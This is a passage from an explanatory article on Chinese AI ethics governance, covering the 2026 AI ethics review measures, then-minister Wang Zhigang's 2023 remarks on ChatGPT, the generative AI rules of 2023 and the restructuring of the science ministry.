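| Had an ethics committee | 86.9% | 77.8% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Committees with fewer than seven members | 11.6% | 16.1% | None reported | 76.5% |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and only four, under 5 per cent of the companies, had one that met the measures' minimum size. Committees outside hospitals were also short of members trained in ethics, law or sociology. Over 80 per cent of all the organisations had given some ethics training, but this was mostly lectures and reading official documents, with little practice in reviewing cases.

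The organisations' answers on risk look much better, perhaps too good, with 95.5 per cent claiming to assess ethical risks actively and 88.5 per cent claiming to have a monitoring mechanism. Sixty-seven companies claimed to have such a mechanism, although only 47 had any ethics rules. Some of them must have been counting ordinary project management as ethics monitoring.

Some companies could lawfully use another organisation's committee, so these figures don't measure how many broke the rules. Zhou and colleagues point out that drug companies largely depend on hospitals for review. The companies surveyed also aren't a sample of AI companies. Biomedicine has the longest tradition of ethics review in China, so AI companies probably did worse, but the survey doesn't show how much worse.

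### AI gets its own measures, 2025–2026

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and ten other bodies, including Wang's former ministry, published draft measures specifically for AI. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates them. His former ministry kept general guidance of science ethics and the national register of committees, but the industry ministry took charge of AI ethics.

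The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026 and has been in force since it was issued. The industry ministry announced it on 3 April. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the rules a "trial guideline", which understates their force, since they impose duties and refer to penalties. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial English translation.

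Reviewers must now consider six things:

1. **Well-being:** whether the work has scientific and social value and its benefits justify its risks.
2. **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and whether there are safeguards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation", a term usually associated with apps that squeeze delivery riders and drivers.
3. **Control:** whether the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation.
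4. **Transparency:** whether the developer reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks.
5. **Traceability:** whether logs record what happened at every stage.
6. **Privacy:** whether personal data has sufficient protection.

The third item turns part of the 2021 passage on human control into something a committee can check before approving a project. The fifth does the same for the 2019 call for "traceable" systems and specifies logging as the method.

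The final text gives privacy its own heading, which is an improvement on the draft, but other changes weakened the text. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse as well as intended use, while the final text mentions only the expected application. This omission is hard to justify because misuse is a large part of what worries people about AI. The final text also leaves out the draft's call for logs precise enough to identify who was responsible when something went wrong.

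Article 9 of the measures refers back to the 2023 rule, which requires an ethics committee only for organisations that do sensitive research. Geopolitechs therefore overstates the requirement when it reads the measures as applying it to every organisation that develops AI. Organisations without a capable committee can use new "service centres", which offer review, training and advice. A centre may carry out the first or the second review of a project, but not both. For the many companies that the survey found without a proper committee, using these centres is probably more realistic than setting up a seven-member committee, provided that the centres don't compete for customers by being lenient.

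The list of AI work that needs a second review repeats the 2023 list almost word for word. It does not name general-purpose models or AI agents, which need a second review only if they fit one of the list's three descriptions. Article 26 exempts systems from the second review if they already go through registration or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and those procedures cover ethics. This could exempt much of the public-opinion category.

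The final measures refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress for penalties, while the draft named only the law on scientific progress. The measures therefore now point explicitly to laws under which the developer of the loan model could be penalized for mishandling applicants' data. If the developer collected the data lawfully but built an unfair model without a review, it would still have broken the measures, but they don't specify which of the four laws would set the punishment.

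The bank that only bought the model falls largely outside these rules. Zhu Yue (2025), a legal scholar at Tongji University, observed in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* that the draft placed its duties on organisations such as universities and companies. He suggested extending ethical norms to individual users gradually and gently, giving addiction to AI and the digital "resurrection" of dead relatives as examples. The Ethical Norms had already addressed users four years earlier, but without any means of enforcement.

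Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces that host national AI industry zones. The stated reasons included algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. On 26 August the ministry told a press conference that it was organising review and support work in several cities, according to the Beijing News (2026). The measures already apply nationwide, but the ministry is still testing how to carry them out.

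## AI promotion policy and the ChatGPT remarks of early 2023

Ethics was a small part of the science ministry's work on AI under Wang. The ministry mostly tried to get companies and cities to build and use the technology. Wang usually discussed AI promotion and ethics together, as he did twice in early 2023 when reporters asked him about ChatGPT.

### Platforms, pilot zones and scenarios

In an open innovation platform, a large company shares some of its AI tools with smaller firms and researchers, with the ministry's backing. The ministry named the first four companies in November 2017, before Wang became minister. Baidu's platform was for self-driving cars and Tencent's was for medical imaging. A small firm that wants to sell software for reading lung scans, for example, can build on Tencent's tools.

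In August 2019 the ministry named ten more companies as national champions. Two of them, Megvii and JD.com, were also helping to write the rules of conduct, because they had people on the governance committee. The committee had published its eight principles ten weeks earlier. By May 2023 Wang counted 32 innovation platforms across the country, China Daily reported.

The pilot zones gave a similar role to local governments. Cities applied to the ministry with their own plans, and the ministry's guidelines of August 2019 aimed for about twenty zones by 2023. The ministry approved eighteen, made up of seventeen cities and Deqing, a county in Zhejiang province. Of the ministry's promotion schemes, this one had the clearest link to governance. Under the guidelines, zones were to try out policies, including on data sharing and protection, and run "social experiments" on how AI affects people and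 organisations. But when Chen Jiachang, the head of the ministry's high-tech department, described the zones in February 2023, he mentioned only that they encouraged uses of AI suited to local conditions. His remarks appear in English in the Pekingnology newsletter article *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*.

In the summer of 2022 the ministry turned to application scenarios, which are real settings for testing AI and spreading its use. It issued guidance with five other departments, then named a first batch of ten scenarios: farms, ports, mines, factories, homes, education, self-driving, medical diagnosis, courts and supply chains.

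Wang liked to use the smart port as an example. Its software assigns ships to berths, decides the order for loading containers and where to stack them, and directs driverless vehicles between the cranes and the yard. A port is a sensible place to start because it is closed to the public, one operator controls most of it, and everyone can see whether ships leave sooner. The operator also knows what it needs, which was Wang's main argument for application scenarios. He wanted users' needs, as well as research, to drive the application of AI, according to CCTV+'s *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023).

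Ports are also an easy case ethically, apart from the dockers who may lose their jobs to machines. Wang had put employment first among AI's risks in 2017, but no report of his 2023 remarks on ports has him mentioning it. Courts and medicine are much harder cases, because mistakes there can do people far more harm than a delayed shipment. Chen said that AI systems for diagnosing and treating more than 3,000 common diseases were already in use in over 27,000 community clinics and similar institutions. He cited this to show how widely AI had spread, but gave no error rates.

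### 24 February 2023: three versions of one answer

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 but had not made it available in mainland China, and Chinese regulators had reportedly told Tencent and Alibaba not to offer access to it. At a government press conference on 24 February 2023, a Reuters journalist asked the ministry what it thought of ChatGPT and how it would respond to the ethical issues.

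Chen answered first and at length. In Pekingnology's translation, he called ChatGPT a "phenomena application" with vast possibilities and listed the government's plans, committees and ethics documents. He also set out four tasks for the ministry: an open system for AI research, wider use of AI in the economy, a governance system to keep AI safe and controllable, and open cooperation. Wang then added "a few points", which journalists reported in three different ways.

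Dawn (2023), a Pakistani newspaper, reported in an unsigned story that Wang did not want ethics to limit technologies like ChatGPT so much that they could not develop effectively. He also cautioned that all technological achievements have "two sides". Bloomberg's *China Prepares to Police AI as ChatGPT Frenzy Spreads* (2023) led with coming regulation and reported Wang's remarks that rules would take time and "will come after we understand the technology". Stephen Chen's South China Morning Post article, *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, reported that "how to strengthen ethical regulation" was one of the government's major concerns, but noted that Wang gave no details.

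One sentence appears in nearly the same form in several accounts, and it is the best evidence of what Wang said. In Pekingnology's version, China has taken "corresponding measures in terms of ethics for any new technology", including AI, so that science does good and no harm and its benefits are better realized. Stephen Chen's quotation is close to this. Bloomberg appears to quote the same sentence, but in the future tense and with "(to regulate them)" added. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a translator could turn a remark about existing practice into a promise of new rules, and the bracketed words make that promise sound firmer.

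In Pekingnology's text, Wang says something very similar to the phrase about strengthening ethical regulation, but he is restating the journalist's question about how China can promote development while strengthening ethical norms, given that technology is a double-edged sword. He may well have shared the concern, but the remark is weak evidence that ethics was at the top of his mind.

Dawn's "not limited too much" and Bloomberg's "after we understand" each appear in only one of these accounts. Pekingnology's translation, which has neither phrase, may be abridged. Dawn's version at least fits the shared sentence, which treats ethics as a way to get more benefit from technology. The remarks suggest only that Wang thought China's usual approach to ethics was adequate for ChatGPT and that he wanted the technology to develop. He announced no new rule. The closest thing to an announcement was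 the governance system on Chen's list of tasks, and Chen put research and wider use ahead of it.

State media didn't treat the event as a warning either. CGTN's short report opened with the ministry's support for the AI industry and quoted only Chen. Investors seem to have interpreted the event the same way, since shares in the AI chipmaker Cambricon rose 7.3 per cent that day, Bloomberg reported.

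### 5 March 2023: Messi and the wait for OpenAI's level

Nine days later, in the ministers' corridor, Wang discussed ChatGPT again and spoke more about the technology. He said the underlying field, natural language processing, was many years old, and that ChatGPT stood out because it effectively combined large amounts of data, strong computing power and good algorithms. He then made two comparisons, which Global Times' *China has done a lot of planning, research in AI chatbots* (2023) gives in full. Everyone can make an engine, he said, but the quality differs, and football is all dribbling and shooting, "but it's not easy to be good as Messi".

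Wang thought ChatGPT was hard to match because it combined speed with quality. CCTV+ quotes him as saying that AI can understand people's language and hold a conversation through slow calculation, but that doing so in real time is difficult. This is a fair point about engineering, because answering millions of users quickly with a large model takes a great deal of computing power, but it is only part of the explanation. OpenAI already had a large language model in 2020, and it turned that line of models into a usable assistant largely through further training on people's judgements of the models' answers. Wang doesn't seem to have mentioned this training.

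The reports also do not record Wang mentioning two obstacles particular to China, which South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) named as censorship and restrictions on chips. The United States had barred the export of some advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies the year before. Chinese authorities also hold companies responsible for what appears on their services, which makes a model that gives unpredictable answers an awkward product.

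Wang did not say when China would catch up, and English versions of his remarks differ. CCTV+ has "it may still take some time to reach the level of OpenAI", while the South China Morning Post has "wait and see". Science and Technology Daily printed the Chinese phrase 拭目以待, literally "to wipe one's eyes and wait", which is closer to "wait and see" and can sound hopeful.

Wang's remark was still frank for a Chinese minister. On 24 February, according to CGTN, Chen had said that Chinese institutions and companies had already developed ChatGPT-like technologies at "an internationally advanced level". His example combined pictures, text and sound, so he may have been using a different measure. Wang's assessment was more accurate for chatbots open to the public.

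Wang said little about ethics. He hoped for good results from both Chinese and foreign companies, and said that China must also regulate the ethics of science and technology to gain the benefits and avoid the harms. He cited the eight principles of 2019, suggesting that China had been the first to propose them, which is doubtful, and then turned to smart ports. The principles were nearly four years old and contained nothing specific to chatbots, such as what a company should do when its model invents facts. Xinhua's *China to better use AI to serve socio-economic development* (2023), the version on the central government's English website, kept one sentence on ethics, at the end.

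### Where Chinese models stand in 2026

Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in a recorded demonstration less than two weeks after Wang spoke. *Beijing state media warns against 'excessive hype' around A.I* (Gordon, 2023) reported that SenseTime and Alibaba followed with theirs on 10 and 11 April. These chatbots were imitations at first, and a state newspaper was already warning of a "valuation bubble" in AI shares.

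Chinese models have long since passed the ChatGPT of March 2023. In a speech in June 2026, Wang's successor, Yin Hejun, named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM as internationally leading models and said they had built an open-source ecosystem. People's Daily printed his remarks in *建设科技强国 支撑高质量发展* (2026). He was right about open models, since by late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese. But they remained some months behind the strongest American systems, so China had not yet reached OpenAI's level if that means the best model available at the time.

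### The internet regulator's rules of April and July 2023

On 11 April 2023, less than seven weeks after Wang had reportedly said that rules would take time, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on generative AI. Companies would have to submit a service for a security assessment before offering it to the public. In a comment that Gordon reproduced, Zichen Wang, a different Wang who writes Pekingnology, said he thought this amounted to a licence. The final rules came out in July and took effect on 15 August. When they came out, *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* (Confino, 2023) presented them as a model for other countries.

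The minister may not have known what was coming, but there are other explanations. The final rules came five months after the question, which is some time, if not much. He may also have been thinking of the kind of rule his own ministry makes, since the question was about ethics. If so, his forecast was good. The general measures on ethics review are dated September 2023, and AI did not get its own ethics review measures until March 2026.

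Bloomberg's other phrase, that rules would follow once China understood the technology, is harder to defend. The internet regulator already had rules on deepfakes, in force from January 2023, that covered some machine-written text, and it extended the same approach to chatbots without waiting for a settled understanding of them. It could move fast because it was asking familiar questions about what a service would publish and who would be responsible for it. Officials can make a company answer those questions without knowing how a language model works. It takes much longer to establish whether a model is fair or whether people can keep control of it.

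The science ministry was one of seven bodies that signed the final rules, and it may have argued for some of the changes that made them milder than the draft, such as an exemption for research and development not offered to the public. But the Cyberspace Administration led the work and held the power that mattered to companies. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in February that Ernie Bot would open to the public in March, but the general public got it at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. No company had to delay a chatbot because of the eight principles or the Ethical Norms.

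### The ministry loses its industrial policy

Days after the Messi interview, the government put a plan to the legislature that broke up Wang's ministry. People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023) lists the duties it was to give away:

| Duty | New home |
|---|---|
| Plans and policy for high-tech industry, science parks, technology markets and services | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
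| Science for farming and rural areas | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Science for social development | The state planning commission, the environment ministry, the health commission and others |
| Recruiting foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |

The ministry kept responsibility for basic research, national laboratories, major research projects, research integrity and international cooperation, but lost several of the centres that ran its research programmes. The aim was for the ministry to plan and coordinate science across the government and leave more of the detailed management to others.

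The Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission above the ministry to direct science policy for the whole country. The ministry became the commission's working office, which gave the ministry a new source of influence, and the national science and technology ethics committee became an expert body under the commission. Yin later described the changes as a systematic rebuilding of how China leads and manages science in a People's Daily article on reform.

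The first row of the table matters most for AI. Under Wang the ministry had both written ethical norms and promoted the industry, and the promotion work was now largely moving elsewhere. This probably explains why the industry ministry led the AI ethics review measures of 2025 and 2026. The conflict between promoting AI and restraining it moved with the work, since the industry ministry has at least as strong an interest in the success of Chinese AI companies.

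The handover was not immediate. On 18 May 2023 Wang opened the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin still speaking as the minister for AI. He promised new regional centres and technology platforms, with companies in the lead, according to Global Times' *China to push AI-enabled economic, social development* (2023). China Daily reported that he also mentioned the ethical governance of AI and called on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs around the world to cooperate on it. He put the core AI industry at more than 500 billion yuan and counted over 4,200 major AI companies, about 16 per cent of the world's total. (One of the newspaper's stories has 42 million companies, plainly a slip.)

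The ministry also kept a role in AI diplomacy. Its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui led the Chinese delegation to the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*.

### Departure and later activity

Wang had left office by the time of that summit. The legislature's standing committee removed him on 24 October 2023 and appointed Yin, an engineer and former vice-minister at the same ministry. *Yin Hejun appointed as minister of science and technology* (Jiang, 2023) reports that Yin had already taken over as the ministry's Party secretary that month.

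The same decision removed Li Shangfu as defence minister and Qin Gang as state councillor, as China Daily's *Top legislature approves laws, decision* (2023) reported. Both men had disappeared from public view months before, but there is no sign that Wang was in trouble. He was past 65, the usual retirement age for ministers, and the finance minister Liu Kun, also in his mid-sixties, was removed at the same time.

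Wang has also continued to appear in public. He sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the legislature each March. On 7 March 2026 he spoke to reporters there about China's scientific achievements over the previous five years. CCTV+'s *China sees fruitful sci-tech innovation achievements in 2021-2025* (2026) reports that he gave the example of a train designed to run at 450 kilometres per hour. He has made no widely reported statement on AI governance since leaving the ministry.
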